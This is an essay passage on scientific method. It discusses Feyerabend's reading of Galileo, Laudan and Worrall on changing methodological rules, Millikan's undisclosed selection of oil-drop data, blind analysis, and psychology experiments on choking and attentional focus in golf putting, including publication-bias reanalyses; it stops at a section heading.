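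Feyerabend concluded that scientists have broken every rule of method at some time, and that they had to for science to progress. He denied that his famous slogan "anything goes" was a principle he held, calling it "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history".

### One rule, every rule, or the stating of rules

Someone might conclude from Galileo's case that a particular rule is wrong, that no rule holds without exception, or that stating rules does harm. These conclusions are easy to confuse.

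The case refutes the crude rule that scientists should drop a theory as soon as a repeatable observation contradicts it, since Galileo would have dropped the right theory. It is much less clear that he broke Popper's rule about rescue hypotheses. His assumption that moving bodies keep moving implies that a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship will land at the foot of the mast. Pierre Gassendi tested this in 1640 on a galley off Marseille, and the stone landed where Salviati had said it would. The assumption thus made Galileo's theory easier to test, as Popper's rule requires. Galileo did, however, break the rule that words should keep their meanings, and it is hard to see how he could have answered Simplicio otherwise.

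Historians have also objected to Feyerabend's picture of Galileo. Galileo did not invent the idea that people don't see a motion they share, since Nicole Oresme had used a ship to make the same point in the fourteenth century. Galileo also used logical argument, not only persuasion. Salviati complains that the Aristotelians assume what they want to prove, because a spectator who sees the stone keep close to the wall can infer that it falls vertically only if he already knows that the wall is standing still. This is an ordinary logical objection, and Maurice Finocchiaro's *Galileo and the Art of Reasoning* (1980) finds a great deal of such reasoning in the *Dialogue*.

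Salviati's boast that he needs no experiment is also poor evidence that Galileo had done none. Stillman Drake reported in 1973 that Galileo's unpublished notes, from about 1608, record an experiment with a ball that rolled down a slope and off the edge of a table. Galileo compared where it landed with where it should have landed if it kept its horizontal speed, and the distances agreed to within about 3%. He also told a correspondent in 1624 that he had tried the experiment on the ship. Feyerabend seems to have mistaken Galileo's way of presenting the idea for his reasons for believing it.

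One episode cannot establish that no rule holds without exception, and Feyerabend said so. He thought his historical examples only made it plausible. Nola and Sankey add that he aimed almost all his criticism at the rules of Popper's school, which is a small sample. Rules that have exceptions can still be useful, as traffic lights are even though ambulances go through red ones. Feyerabend told his critics, "I do not argue that we should proceed without rules and standards." He thought of them as rules of thumb, each good in some situations, with no complete list of the situations. Nola and Sankey show that his quarrel with Popper and Lakatos was over whether one set of rules justifies every good move in science. He agreed that some rule justifies each good move, but thought it might be a different rule each time.

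The tower example does not support the idea that stating rules does harm, because the Copernicans' problem was a pair of assumptions that hardly anybody had stated. Feyerabend may be right that Galileo disguised what he was doing, but Galileo still had to have Simplicio state the old view before Salviati could attack it. This is Popper's argument from criticism, applied to an assumption rather than a theory.

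Feyerabend had written, in *Philosophy of Science: A Subject with a Great Past* (1970), that openly philosophical principles were essential to building Galileo's science. He thought the harm began later, with Newton, who presented his discoveries as the product of strict rules and, in Feyerabend's opinion, broke every one of them. Readers trusted the theories because the method looked sound, and trusted the method because the theories worked, so they found it hard to criticise either. This danger is real, but it comes from describing a method falsely, and Feyerabend could accuse Newton of this only because Newton had written his rules down.

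Feyerabend himself advised scientists to develop theories that contradict the accepted one, however well confirmed it is. His best example is Brownian motion, the endless jitter of tiny particles in a liquid. It conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics in its original form, because the particles keep drawing movement from the heat of the surrounding liquid. Feyerabend guessed that physicists would have dismissed the jitter as a curiosity if none of them had been working on a rival theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules. His advice is as easy to state and teach as any of Popper's rules, and it raises the same question of whether people who follow it do better.

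### Worrall and Laudan on changing the rules

The American philosopher Larry Laudan thought that history could answer questions of this kind. In *Science and Values* (1984) he argued that scientists can have good reasons to change their methods and even their aims, as well as their theories. Sankey's *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* (1996) follows the resulting dispute between Laudan and John Worrall, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, where Popper and Lakatos had taught.

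Worrall objected in 1988 that if every standard can change, nobody can show that science has progressed, only that it has progressed by today's standards. An Aristotelian could say the opposite by his own standards, and neither side would be wrong. Worrall therefore wanted a core of principles that never changes.

Laudan replied in 1989 that a fixed core would not help, because people can use a bad method for three thousand years without changing it. He called "Scientists always do it the same way" a slogan for a bumper sticker, and argued that a method has to be shown to be better than its rivals.

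He thought people could show this by treating rules as advice about how to achieve an aim. "Avoid ad hoc hypotheses" is incomplete until somebody adds an aim, as in "if you want very risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses". Past cases can then count for or against the rule, just as they can for "if you want the dough to rise, keep it warm". If one way of working has regularly achieved an aim and its rivals have not, people should expect it to do better in future.

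In medicine, for example, after tests like those of Mesmer's magnetism had shown the power of belief, doctors began to hide from patients whether they were getting the real treatment. When doctors later learned that their own expectations also affected the results, they hid this information from themselves too. Each discovery gave them a reason to change the rules. But a defender of Worrall can answer that one standard stayed the same throughout, that a good test should rule out other plausible explanations.

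Worrall also argued that Laudan's demand for justification has no end. Anyone who offers evidence for a rule needs another rule to judge it, and then evidence for that second rule, so at some point people have to stop arguing and dogmatically assert a few basic principles. Laudan stopped at the principle that what has worked better before will probably work better again. Sankey concedes that a sceptic can question this principle too, but thinks this matters little, because philosophers who disagree about most other rules can accept it, and without it nobody could learn from experience.

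Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, is more critical of Laudan. Laudan also held that scientists should give up any aim they cannot achieve. If his only reason is that scientists do reason this way, he has no fixed standard for judging changes of aim, because they may one day reason differently. Freedman accepts that some relativism follows but denies that it makes science irrational.

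Worrall seems right that people need something fixed to argue about methods, but it can be very little, and it only has to stay fixed while the argument lasts. Alan Chalmers takes a similar middle position in *What Is This Thing Called Science?*, using Galileo's telescope as his example. Galileo asked his opponents to accept a new standard, that a telescope shows the sizes of the planets better than the naked eye does. Chalmers points out, against Feyerabend, that Galileo could argue for this standard from things his opponents already accepted, such as the fact that a distant flame looks too large at night. Salviati and Simplicio likewise disagree about most of physics but agree about what happens on a ship.

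On Laudan's view, Galileo's success after breaking a rule is one case against it, but the rule might still do better than its rivals over hundreds of cases. Laudan thought the historical record was already evidence against one rule important to Popper, that people who want reliable predictions should reject ad hoc hypotheses. But Nola and Sankey note that he and his colleagues mostly checked rules against single episodes instead of counting results over many. Faust and Meehl's calculations suggest that they would have needed a great many episodes.

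To count how often a rule has worked, historians also need it stated explicitly, so that they can tell who followed it. Even "avoid ad hoc hypotheses" is too vague, since Lakatos distinguished three meanings of "ad hoc". Galileo's assumption that moving bodies keep moving was ad hoc if the term means that he adopted it to save a theory, but not if it means that it made the theory harder to test. Historians could therefore disagree about whether he succeeded by breaking the rule or by following it.

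Preregistration, the modern practice of recording an analysis plan before seeing the data, is much easier to assess, because anyone can compare the plan with the published paper. Historians have far less evidence about a physicist who decides by feel which measurements to trust. His notebooks may show which ones he kept, but not whether he followed a rule or what it was.

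## Millikan's oil drops: judging data without a written rule

The American physicist Robert Millikan won the Nobel Prize in 1923, partly for measuring the electron's charge. His notebooks from 1911 and 1912 contain many measurements that he left out of his results, sometimes with a few words about why. He never wrote down a full rule for which measurements to keep, and he told his readers that he had kept them all.

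### How the experiment worked

Millikan (1913), in *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, described spraying fine drops of clock oil into the air between two metal plates and watching one drop at a time. With the plates switched off, he timed the drop as it fell about a centimetre at a steady speed. He then put about 5,000 volts across the plates, which pulled the drop back up because it carried a small electric charge, and he timed the rise. He could keep one drop going up and down for 45 minutes.

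Sometimes the drop caught a stray charged molecule from the air, and its rising speed suddenly changed. The charge on the drop is proportional to the sum of its falling and rising speeds. Drop No. 6, for example, fell in 11.88 seconds, covering about 0.084 of the distance each second. It first rose in 80.7 seconds, then in 22.4 and then in 140.6. Adding the falling speed to each rising speed gives 0.0966, 0.1289 and 0.0914. Dividing these sums by 18, 24 and 17 gives about 0.00537 every time, so the drop seems to have carried 18 equal units of charge, then 24, then 17.

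Millikan could work out the size of a lump from the changes in the sum of the speeds alone, and see whether it matched the divisor that fit the sums themselves. At the next change the sum shifted by 0.00535, which is a single lump. This check was useful because a fitting divisor may be easy to find when the numbers are as large as 24.

To turn this into a charge, he also needed the voltage, the density of the oil and the viscosity of air, which is how strongly air resists things moving through it. He had to correct for very small drops, because they slip between the air molecules and fall faster than the standard formula, Stokes's law, predicts. His answer was 4.774, give or take 0.009 (in units of 10<sup>-10</sup> electrostatic units, like the other charges below).

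Millikan based the paper on 58 drops. He stressed that "this is not a selected group of drops" and said they were all the ones he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days.

### Holton, Franklin and Goodstein on the missing drops

In *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978), the historian of science Gerald Holton compared the paper with Millikan's notebooks and found that the statement was untrue. Millikan had often worked out the charge soon after measuring a drop and written a comment beside it. Allchin's *Flirting with Fraud* (1992) lists several of these comments, including "Exactly right", "Publish this Beautiful one", "Too high by 1½%" and "Error high will not use".

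Holton thought that Millikan treated odd drops as bad measurements because he had been convinced from the start that electricity comes in equal lumps. He did not accuse Millikan of fraud. Millikan's rival in Vienna, Felix Ehrenhaft, took odd readings at face value and reported charges smaller than an electron's. Allchin says that Ehrenhaft resisted throwing out any run. Keeping everything is about the simplest rule anyone could write down, and Ehrenhaft followed it and reached the wrong answer. But he might have gone wrong under any rule, because he used tiny fragments of metal, and Millikan pointed out that the density and roundness of solid particles are always a little uncertain.

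The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin went through the notebooks drop by drop. He counted 175 drops, according to Franklin (1998), in *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results*. Millikan took the first 68 before 13 February 1912, while he was still fighting air currents in the apparatus, and Franklin thinks he had good reason to leave those out. Millikan then measured 107 more:

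| What happened to the drop | Number |
|---|---|
| Millikan published it | 58 |
| He never calculated its charge, probably because he had enough drops | 22 |
| It was too small for his correction to Stokes's law | 12 |
| He had too few measurements of it | 5 |
| The apparatus was not working properly | 2 |
| He had no apparent reason to leave it out | 2 |
| Its charge came to about 0.6 of an electron's | 1 |
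| Its charge disagreed with what he expected, and Franklin found no other reason | 5 |

Millikan also left out some of the timings for 30 of the drops he did publish. For at least 19 drops, he departed from the calculation method he said he had used throughout.

Franklin then recalculated the charge to see how much difference this made. Millikan based his final figure on the 23 drops that needed only a small correction for size. He got 4.778 from them, then adjusted the viscosity, which changed it to 4.774. Franklin got 4.773 from all the timings for those 23 drops, with the viscosity Millikan had used to get 4.778. He got 4.780 from nearly all the usable drops, published or not. These figures differ by less than 0.2%.

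The selection did make the measurements look more consistent than they were. For the 23 drops, Millikan's figures gave a statistical error of 0.002, and Franklin's gave 0.004. But this hardly affected the published uncertainty of 0.009, because Millikan had calculated that from the possible errors in his instruments and in the viscosity of air.

Franklin nevertheless concluded that Millikan "tuned his cuts", meaning he adjusted his choice of data to get the result he wanted, and that he seems to have worded the paper to hide this. Franklin also thinks Millikan knew the effect was small, because he had calculated the charges he was leaving out. That is possible, but Millikan doesn't seem to have made the full comparison, and if he had, he could have printed it and would have had no reason to hide his choices.

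The Caltech physicist David Goodstein took Millikan's side in *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2000). According to the American Physical Society, he thinks that Millikan left out drops because the observations were incomplete, and that the accusations of fraud are unwarranted. That would explain some, and perhaps many, of the exclusions in Franklin's list, but it is harder to reconcile with the comment "Too high by 1½%", or with the five drops for which Franklin could find no other reason. Even if Millikan had a good reason to leave out each of those drops, he should have told his readers that he left them out.

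### Polanyi on skill and maxims

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that skilled people, including scientists, follow rules they do not know they are following. His account would explain how an experimenter could judge well without a written rule.

Polanyi distinguished focal from subsidiary awareness. Someone hammering in a nail has focal awareness of the nail, which he is attending to, and subsidiary awareness of the handle pressing against his palm. The feeling in his palm guides the next blow, but he doesn't attend to it for its own sake. Polanyi thought nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. If a pianist shifts his attention from the piece to his fingers, he gets confused and may have to stop. Like the centipede, he is attending to movements that work only while he attends to something else.

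Polanyi thought rules could be useful. He called the rules of an art "maxims", and held that only people who already have good practical knowledge of the art can understand or apply them. A maxim of golf may help a golfer, but it cannot replace the skill.

Millikan published something like a maxim for choosing drops. For the most accurate result, he wrote, he had kept "for the most part" to drops that took between 10 and 40 seconds to fall. Faster drops are hard to time, and slower ones drift with the air and jitter with Brownian motion. The economist Nathaniel Wilcox, in *Robert A. Millikan meets the credibility revolution* (2016), notes that nobody knows how Millikan chose those limits. A student with a stopwatch could apply them but would not know when to make an exception. Niaz, in *The Oil Drop Experiment*, reports that physicists and philosophers of science still consider the experiment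 difficult, mainly because the right drops are hard to select.

Some of the notebook comments fit Polanyi's account well. Millikan noticed that one drop flickered as though it were lopsided, and another time he wrote only that something was wrong. But he could easily state many of his reasons, such as a doubtful voltage or an unsteady temperature.

A more serious difficulty is that Millikan often knew the result when he judged a drop. When he called one a "beauty", he may have meant that the conditions were good, as Allchin suggests, or that the charge was close to what he expected. He may not have known which, because people can sense that something is wrong with a measurement without knowing why.

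The drop that Millikan measured at 0.6 of an electron's charge shows how hard it is to tell rejecting bad data from rejecting unwelcome data. He measured it on 16 April 1912, and Franklin counts it among his most consistent measurements. Millikan first wrote that he would publish it, then later wrote "Won't work" in the corner of the page. Franklin and William Fairbank Jr. found in 1982 that his apparatus gave unreliable results for drops with more than about 30 electron charges, and this one had more than 50. So Millikan was right to leave it out. But he cannot have known this reason, since he wrote in 1913 that he could count the charges with certainty up to 100 or 150. As far as anyone can tell, he rejected the drop only because the result contradicted his theory, and he would have had the same reason to reject it if the measurement had been sound and the theory false.

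### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that some intelligent actions must do without a prior rule. He was attacking the idea that acting intelligently always means thinking of a rule first and then carrying it out:

1. Suppose that people act intelligently only if they first consider a rule.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly. They may pick the wrong rule, or misjudge whether it fits the case.
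3. So to consider the rule intelligently, they would first have to consider another rule, and before that another.
4. Nobody could ever finish, so nobody could ever act intelligently.
5. People do act intelligently, so they do not always consider a rule first.

If Millikan had written down the rule "leave out any drop that moving air has disturbed", he would still have had to decide which drops these were. To test for this, he timed the first half of the climb as well as the whole for most drops, because a drop in still air takes half the time to cover half the distance. But his stopwatch readings never matched perfectly, so he also had to decide how large a mismatch to put down to the stopwatch. He could have made a rule for that too, but somebody would still have had to judge whether it suited a drop that flickered.

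The regress shows that some judgment will always remain, but the amount can vary. Timing half the climb left Millikan much less to judge than if he had just looked at the drop and decided whether the air was still.

It also doesn't show that any particular judgment can't be stated, or that stating it does harm. Ryle thought that practice comes before the theory of it, but that the theory can follow. Aristotle noticed that people sometimes reason well and sometimes badly, Izaak Walton noticed the same about fishing, and both could then give their pupils advice.

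The first step of the argument from skill is also a weaker account of following rules than it looks. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that someone who opens a door uses the knowledge that turning the knob will open it, without stopping to think so. A physicist who has learned to check for air currents may likewise do so without reciting the rule. If so, a person can follow an explicit method without attending to it, which the argument assumes is impossible.

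### The viscosity of air and Feynman's story

The modern value of the charge is 4.803, about 0.6% higher than Millikan's. The gap is more than three times the uncertainty he gave. Franklin attributes most of it to the value Millikan used for the viscosity of air. Millikan knew this was one of the weakest points in the method, and explained that a 0.5% error in the viscosity produces a 0.75% error in the charge. At that rate, a viscosity only 0.4% too low would account for the whole gap.

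Millikan averaged what he thought were the best measurements of the viscosity of air by five different methods, and all five were within 0.1% of the average. In a footnote he mentioned work at Leipzig and Halle that had given a value about 1.3% higher, and explained why he didn't trust it. For example, the tubes were too narrow, and several of the observers had used the same one. The true figure seems to lie between the two, though nearer to his. So his result may have lost more accuracy from the measurements he rejected openly, for stated reasons, than from all the drops he left out in private. But anyone who doubted his viscosity figure could look up the sources and measure it again, as physicists did in the 1930s.

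Richard Feynman made Millikan's error famous in a 1974 talk to graduating students at Caltech, later published as "Cargo Cult Science". He said that each later measurement was a little higher than the one before, until they settled at the right value. He explained that physicists who got a number well above Millikan's assumed something was wrong and looked until they found a reason. When their number was close to Millikan's, they "didn't look so hard".

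The published values do not creep upwards like this. SciPython, a website on scientific programming, lists them by date. Millikan gave 4.774 in 1913 and again in 1917, and A. P. R. Wadlund got 4.774 from X-rays in 1928. Raymond Birge's 1929 review gave 4.770, slightly further from the modern value. Millikan (1930), in *The most probable 1930 values of the electron and related constants*, also gave 4.770, and said that only new figures for the speed of light and the ohm had changed his result since 1917.

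From about 1929, Erik Bäcklin in Sweden and others used X-rays and got higher values, of 4.79 and above. For some years physicists argued over whether the X-ray method or the oil-drop method was wrong. In 1935 G. Kellström remeasured the viscosity of air and got a higher figure, which brought the two methods' results much closer together.

Feynman was therefore wrong about the shape of the curve, and the long flat stretch has an innocent explanation, since anyone who repeated the oil-drop experiment with Millikan's viscosity would have reproduced his error. Wadlund's result is harder to explain this way, because the X-ray method doesn't depend on the viscosity of air. It matched Millikan's exactly and was wrong by about four times its stated uncertainty. This is what we would expect if Feynman's explanation were right, but it could also be a coincidence.

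The bias he described is plausible in any case, and it doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose a physicist's mistakes are as likely to push a result up as down. If she checks her work carefully only when the result is surprisingly high, she will correct the mistakes that pushed it up and miss those that pushed it down. Her final answers will tend to be too low, even though each correction is genuine.

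### Hiding the answer

Physicists can prevent this with blind analysis, in which they hide the result from themselves until they have decided how to analyze the data.

Frank Dunnington used an early version of blind analysis at Berkeley in the early 1930s to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He sent electrons round part of a circle in a magnetic field, and the ratio was proportional to the angle between the source and the detector. He asked his machinist to make the angle about 340 degrees without telling him the exact value. A one-degree difference would change the ratio by about 0.3%, so Dunnington could not tell how close his result was to anyone else's. He could still adjust the apparatus, throw out bad runs and look for errors as he saw fit. He measured the angle only after he had finished everything else.

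Particle physicists now often have a computer add a secret number to the result. They can also use one part of the data to settle the selection rules, then apply those rules to the rest. Franklin describes a group that looked for signs of a new particle in collisions between heavy atoms. The group adjusted its selection rules to maximize the signal in half of its data, and got one so large that chance alone should produce it less than once in a million tries. When it applied the same rules to the other half, it found no signal.

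Suppose an assistant had done the last step of Millikan's arithmetic and multiplied the charge for each drop by a different secret number between 0.9 and 1.1. A drop with a charge of 4.78 might have reached Millikan as 5.11, and one that was 1.5% too high, at 4.85, might have reached him as 4.66. He could not have told which one was high. He could still have rejected a drop because it flickered or because the room was warming up. He could also have compared his two ways of calculating the charge, since the secret number would multiply both. According to Franklin, Millikan wrote "Error high will not use" on 15 March 1912 because the two answers for that drop were too far apart. He could have rejected that drop without knowing the secret number, but not the one he marked "Too high by 1½%" a month later, unless he had found something else wrong with it. Once he had settled his list, the assistant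 would have revealed the secret numbers, and Millikan would have published the result, whatever it was.

Millikan would not have needed a written rule for this. Unlike a researcher who has preregistered a plan, a physicist working blind can keep examining the data and changing the procedure until the result is revealed. Polanyi's skilled experimenter could still use all of his skill, but he would not know whether a decision moved the result towards the value he expected.

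Knowing the result is sometimes useful, because a strange value may be the first sign of a fault. Multiplying each result by a secret number between 0.9 and 1.1 would not have disguised the drop that came out at 0.6 of an electron's charge. Whether it should have depends on what Millikan was trying to establish. If he was only measuring the size of the unit of charge, a drop so far out was probably a malfunction, and it was useful to notice it. But Ehrenhaft denied that charge came in equal units, and the drop was evidence in that dispute, so Millikan would have had to report it, along with his reasons for distrusting it.

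Blinding would not have prevented Millikan's error in the viscosity of air either. He had commissioned two new measurements, from Lachlan Gilchrist and I. M. Rapp, neither of whom knew the other's result. The two values agreed to within 1 part in 600, but both were too low.

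## Golf putting: experiments on attention to one's own skill

If the story of the centipede is right, skilled people should do a task worse when they attend to how they do it. Psychologists have often tested this with golf putting. A beginner can become fairly good at it in a few days, and it is easy to score by counting the putts that go in or measuring how far the ball stops from a target. Golfers are also known for choking, or performing worse than their skill allows because the occasion matters.

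The experimenters started from a theory by the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner, whose *Human Performance* (1967) divides the learning of a skill into three stages. In the cognitive stage, a beginner at golf tells herself to keep her head still and take the putter straight back, and her stroke is slow and jerky. In the associative stage, she makes fewer gross mistakes and the separate movements begin to run together. In the autonomous stage, the stroke needs so little attention that she can putt while chatting, and she may no longer be able to say how she does it. Other psychologists describe much the same change as a move from declarative to procedural knowledge.

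On this theory, attention to the steps should help a beginner, who has nothing else to go on, but it makes an expert break a single smooth movement into pieces and run them one by one, as she did when she was learning. Psychologists call this explicit monitoring. In *Choking under pressure*, a short account of his research, the American psychologist Thomas Carr describes how explicit monitoring might explain choking, with people who badly want to do well trying to control each step of a skill that they should leave to run by itself. Max Weber made the same point about walking, but without an experiment.

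### Learning to putt without rules

Richard Masters, a psychologist then at the University of York, suspected that golfers who choke fall back on the rules they learned as beginners. If so, a golfer who had never learned any rules would have none to fall back on. In *Implicit knowledge, stress and skill failure* (1992), he tested this by having 40 beginners putt 100 balls a day for four days, up a slope from a metre and a half away.

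He assigned them at random to five groups of eight. One group read instructions from golf manuals before each session. Two groups had no instructions and had to call out a random letter whenever a metronome clicked, every second and a half at first and every second later. This left them little attention for working out rules. The other two groups simply tried to improve.

On the fifth day nobody had to call out letters, and Masters put three of the groups under stress. He told them that their payment of £12 could rise to £15 or fall to £1, depending on what a golf expert thought of their putting, though everyone got £12 in the end. A man in a golf pullover then went behind a one-way mirror. A recording of his coughs played throughout the session so that he could leave by a hidden exit.

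| Practice on days 1 to 4 | Day 5 | Putts holed on day 5, compared with day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| With written instructions | Stress | Slightly fewer |
| With no instructions | Stress | Slightly fewer |
| With no instructions | No stress | More |
| While calling out letters | Stress | More |
| While calling out letters | No stress | More |

Masters then asked the participants to write down what they had learned about hitting a good putt. The instructed group listed the most rules, and the groups that had called out letters listed the fewest. The people who had practised with neither instructions nor letters came in between, because they had worked out rules for themselves.

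The results followed the pattern Masters predicted, but neither group that got worse did so by a statistically significant amount, and he called the results "trends rather than statistically significant effects". The five groups did differ significantly in how much they changed, but some of that difference came from the letter groups' improvement. Those groups had just stopped doing a second task, and Masters concluded from a later experiment that stopping it frees attention and can raise scores by itself. His answer was that the stressed letter group improved as much as the unstressed one, when stress should have held it back. But this relies on finding no difference between two groups of eight, and an experiment of that size will usually detect a difference only if it is at least about one and a half standard deviations, which is nearly as large as the height gap between the average man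 and the average woman.

The golfers also had not reached the autonomous stage. On the fourth day they holed about 42% of their putts, while Masters quotes 78% for good golfers at the same distance, though on a flat surface.

Hardy, Mullen and Jones (1996), in *Knowledge and conscious control of motor actions under stress*, tried to remove the problem of the dropped letters. They divided 32 people into four groups, one of which kept up the second task during the stressful session. They expected this group to do as badly as the instructed group, which would have counted against Masters. Instead, both groups that had practised with the second task kept improving under stress, and the instructed group did not. This is better evidence than the original, although failing to improve is milder than choking, and people who practised with a second task also have more room to improve.

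Two years later, Bright and Freedman found no such protection and attributed Masters's result to dropping the letter task. Because the two follow-ups conflicted, Mullen, Hardy and Oldham (2007) returned to both designs in *Implicit and explicit control of motor actions*. They trained 32 people in four groups, three without rules and one with them, and made them anxious at two points during practice. The results again favoured learning without rules. The groups were as small as before, and the case for Masters rests on about a hundred people in three experiments, two of them by overlapping teams.

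Other research on learning without rules has been less encouraging. If this kind of learning makes a movement more automatic, people who learned that way should cope better while doing something else at the same time. In *Does implicit motor learning lead to greater automatization of motor skills*, Kal, Prosée and colleagues (2018) reviewed 25 trials that tested this, with 39 comparisons between groups. Nine comparisons favoured learning without rules, two favoured learning with them, and the rest showed no difference. Most of the trials were too poorly reported for the reviewers to judge how reliable they were.

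Some of the published results can't be right. *A critical re-analysis of six implicit learning papers* (McKay and Carter, 2023) examined papers that one team had published between 2010 and 2021. Differences between the groups often exceeded 100 standard deviations and sometimes 1,000. For height, 100 standard deviations would be about seven metres. Four of the six papers also contained mathematically impossible figures. None of the putting experiments above is among the six, but any count of the studies in favour of learning without rules should leave these papers out.

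### Beilock and Carr: training under a camera

Sian Beilock and Carr published the best-known experiments on choking in *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001). They first tested whether expert golfers putt without attending to the steps. They asked golfers and beginners to describe how one putts in general, and then to describe their last putt. The experts said more than the beginners about putting in general but remembered less about their last putt. The experts remembered much more when they used a putter with a bent and oddly weighted shaft, presumably because they had to think about the stroke again.

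Beilock and Carr then trained 54 beginners for 270 putts each, in one of three ways. One group just practised. Another listened to recorded words while putting and repeated a certain word whenever they heard it. The third putted in front of a video camera, and Scientific American reported at the time that the researchers told them a golf professional would criticise their performance. The camera and the expected criticism were meant to make the learners attend to themselves and their putting.

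After practising, the participants took a calm test and then a test under pressure. For the second test, the experimenters told each person that he or she could win money by improving, but only if a partner also improved, and that the partner had already done so. The group that had simply practised and the group that had listened for the word putted worse under pressure, but the group that had practised in front of the camera did not.

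Beilock and Carr also had people practise alphabet arithmetic, in which they judge whether statements such as "B + 3 = E" are true. A beginner counts forward through the alphabet. After enough practice, people remember the answer, as they do with 7 × 8. Pressure didn't hurt their performance, whichever way they had practised. Beilock and Carr's explanation is that remembering a fact is not a chain of movements, so attention can't break it up.

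In the last experiment they also applied the pressure early, after a few dozen practice putts, and it made the beginners putt better. The people who had trained normally began to choke only after long practice. The theory of stages predicts this pattern if pressure makes people attend to their movements.

The harm may come from a change in attention, rather than from attention to oneself as such. The camera group attended to themselves for hundreds of putts, yet they neither learned badly nor choked like everybody else. On this account, a golfer who has always putted without thinking about her elbow would putt worse if she started to think about it in a play-off, but a golfer who learned with somebody watching her elbow would already be used to thinking about it.

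The group that listened for words is a problem for Masters's explanation, because it too had practised with its attention elsewhere, and this didn't protect it. But its task was less demanding than the one Masters used. Inventing a random letter every second leaves hardly any attention for anything else, while someone listening for a word can still notice that the ball goes left when she turns her wrist. Beilock and Carr's learners may therefore have collected as many rules as people who practise normally.

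It also isn't clear whether practising on camera trained learners to attend to the stroke or just got them used to feeling judged. In *Conquering pressure!* (2024), Cabral, Parma and colleagues ran a larger, similar experiment in which 84 people practised 300 putts over two days, half under mild pressure and half under none. When put under pressure on the third day, the people who had practised without it putted worse, while the others kept up their performance. Training under pressure changed how much effort people reported making and how much they reported attending to their movements, but neither change explained why the trained group kept up its performance. This supports the practical advice to train under some pressure more than it supports Beilock and Carr's theory of why it works.

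Beilock and Carr's effect is not easy to reproduce, either. Katsumata (2023), in *Investigating Choking Under Pressure in Novice Participants Across Digital and Live Platforms*, trained beginners on a putting task adapted from theirs, then offered them money and pretended to record them. The beginners putted better under pressure than before. They also didn't report feeling much more pressure, so the experiment may not have put them under enough to make them choke. This is a problem for the whole literature, because an experimenter can usually blame a missing effect on weak pressure.

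Researchers can test attention more directly by telling people what to attend to, without putting them under pressure. In 2002 Beilock, Carr and two colleagues asked experienced golfers to monitor one part of their stroke, and the golfers putted worse than when they were listening for a sound. The same researchers had footballers dribble a ball round cones while keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched it. This slowed the experienced players and helped the beginners. It also helped the experienced players when they used their weaker foot, with which they were nearly beginners. Beilock later told golfers either to take their time or to putt as fast as they could. According to Scientific American, the beginners did worse when they hurried and the experts did worse when they took their time.

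### Attending to the movement or to its effect

A much larger group of experiments compares attention to the body, which psychologists call an internal focus, with attention to the effect of a movement, such as the path of the ball, which they call an external focus. In 1998 the psychologist Gabriele Wulf and her colleagues had people learn to use a ski simulator, a platform on wheels that slides from side to side. Those who concentrated on the wheels learned better than those who concentrated on their feet. Wulf's explanation is similar to Carr's. She thinks that people who attend to their bodies interfere with processes that would run better by themselves.

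Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning*, combined the results of such experiments. In 73 studies of immediate performance, people with an external focus did better by 0.26 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average performer to about the 60th percentile. In 40 studies that tested people later, after practice, the advantage was 0.58, enough to reach about the 72nd percentile. The advantage did not depend on skill. If this is right, it is a problem for the simple version of the stages theory, which holds that beginners should attend to their own movements.

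The figures depend on the published studies being a fair sample of those researchers ran. With ten people in each group, the groups have to differ by about 0.94 of a standard deviation to reach statistical significance, compared with 0.28 when each group has a hundred. If journals prefer significant results, small studies will be published mainly when they find a large effect, so smaller published studies will tend to report larger effects. Statisticians check for this pattern and use it to estimate what the average would have been if every result had been published.

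McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting bias, not external Focus*, reanalysed Chua and colleagues' data to correct for missing results. Nobody knows exactly how results went missing, so they fitted 36 statistical models that made different assumptions about it, and gave more weight to those that fitted the data better. They found signs of publication bias in every analysis. After correction, the advantage of an external focus for immediate performance fell from 0.26 to 0.01, and the advantage for later performance fell to 0.15, with a plausible range from -0.17 to 0.74. They concluded that "we simply do not know" whether an external focus provides meaningful benefits.

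Chua and colleagues had argued that no amount of publication bias could remove the effect, because even the non-significant results favoured an external focus. McKay and colleagues answered that this holds only if publication depends on significance alone. Researchers may also be more willing to publish a nearly significant result in the expected direction than one in the opposite direction, which would make the published non-significant results favour an external focus too.

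Replicability-Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on a statistics blog, argues that the method pulls estimates towards zero twice. The method starts from the assumption that small effects are more likely than large ones, then averages the result with models in which the effect is exactly zero. A true effect of 0.20 might be estimated as 0.10 after the first step and 0.05 after the second. The post is about the method in general and doesn't discuss attention.

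The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. For later performance, McKay and colleagues' data left about a 43% chance of a real average effect and a 57% chance of an effect of exactly zero. Because the overall average of 0.15 includes that zero, the models that allow for an effect put it at about 0.35, which is large enough to be useful to a coach. The same calculation gives about 0.07 for immediate performance. The critics therefore have a point about learning, but even on their reading there is almost no benefit for someone who is already performing.

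Researchers still disagree about this. Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the pooled mean*, analysed 200 results and also found clear signs of bias, but an external focus still had an advantage after they corrected for it. For later performance, the correction reduced the advantage by about 0.2, from 0.68. Their method adds imaginary missing studies until the results look symmetrical, and simulations by other statisticians suggest that this often removes too little of the bias. A 2025 meta-analysis, *The farther, the better?*, reported an advantage of 0.59 for people who attended to something far from the body, but it covered only eleven studies and had a margin of error from 0.14 to 1.05.

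None of the studies that McKay and colleagues reanalysed had been preregistered. It would be unwise to rest an argument about attention on these averages until someone runs large experiments that journals agree to publish whatever the result. Single experiments with good golfers don't settle the matter either. Augenstein, for example, tested the driving of 30 golfers with handicaps below 15 and found that neither pressure nor the choice of focus made a significant difference. But with about 15 golfers in each group, he could easily have missed a moderate effect.

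### What expert golfers think about

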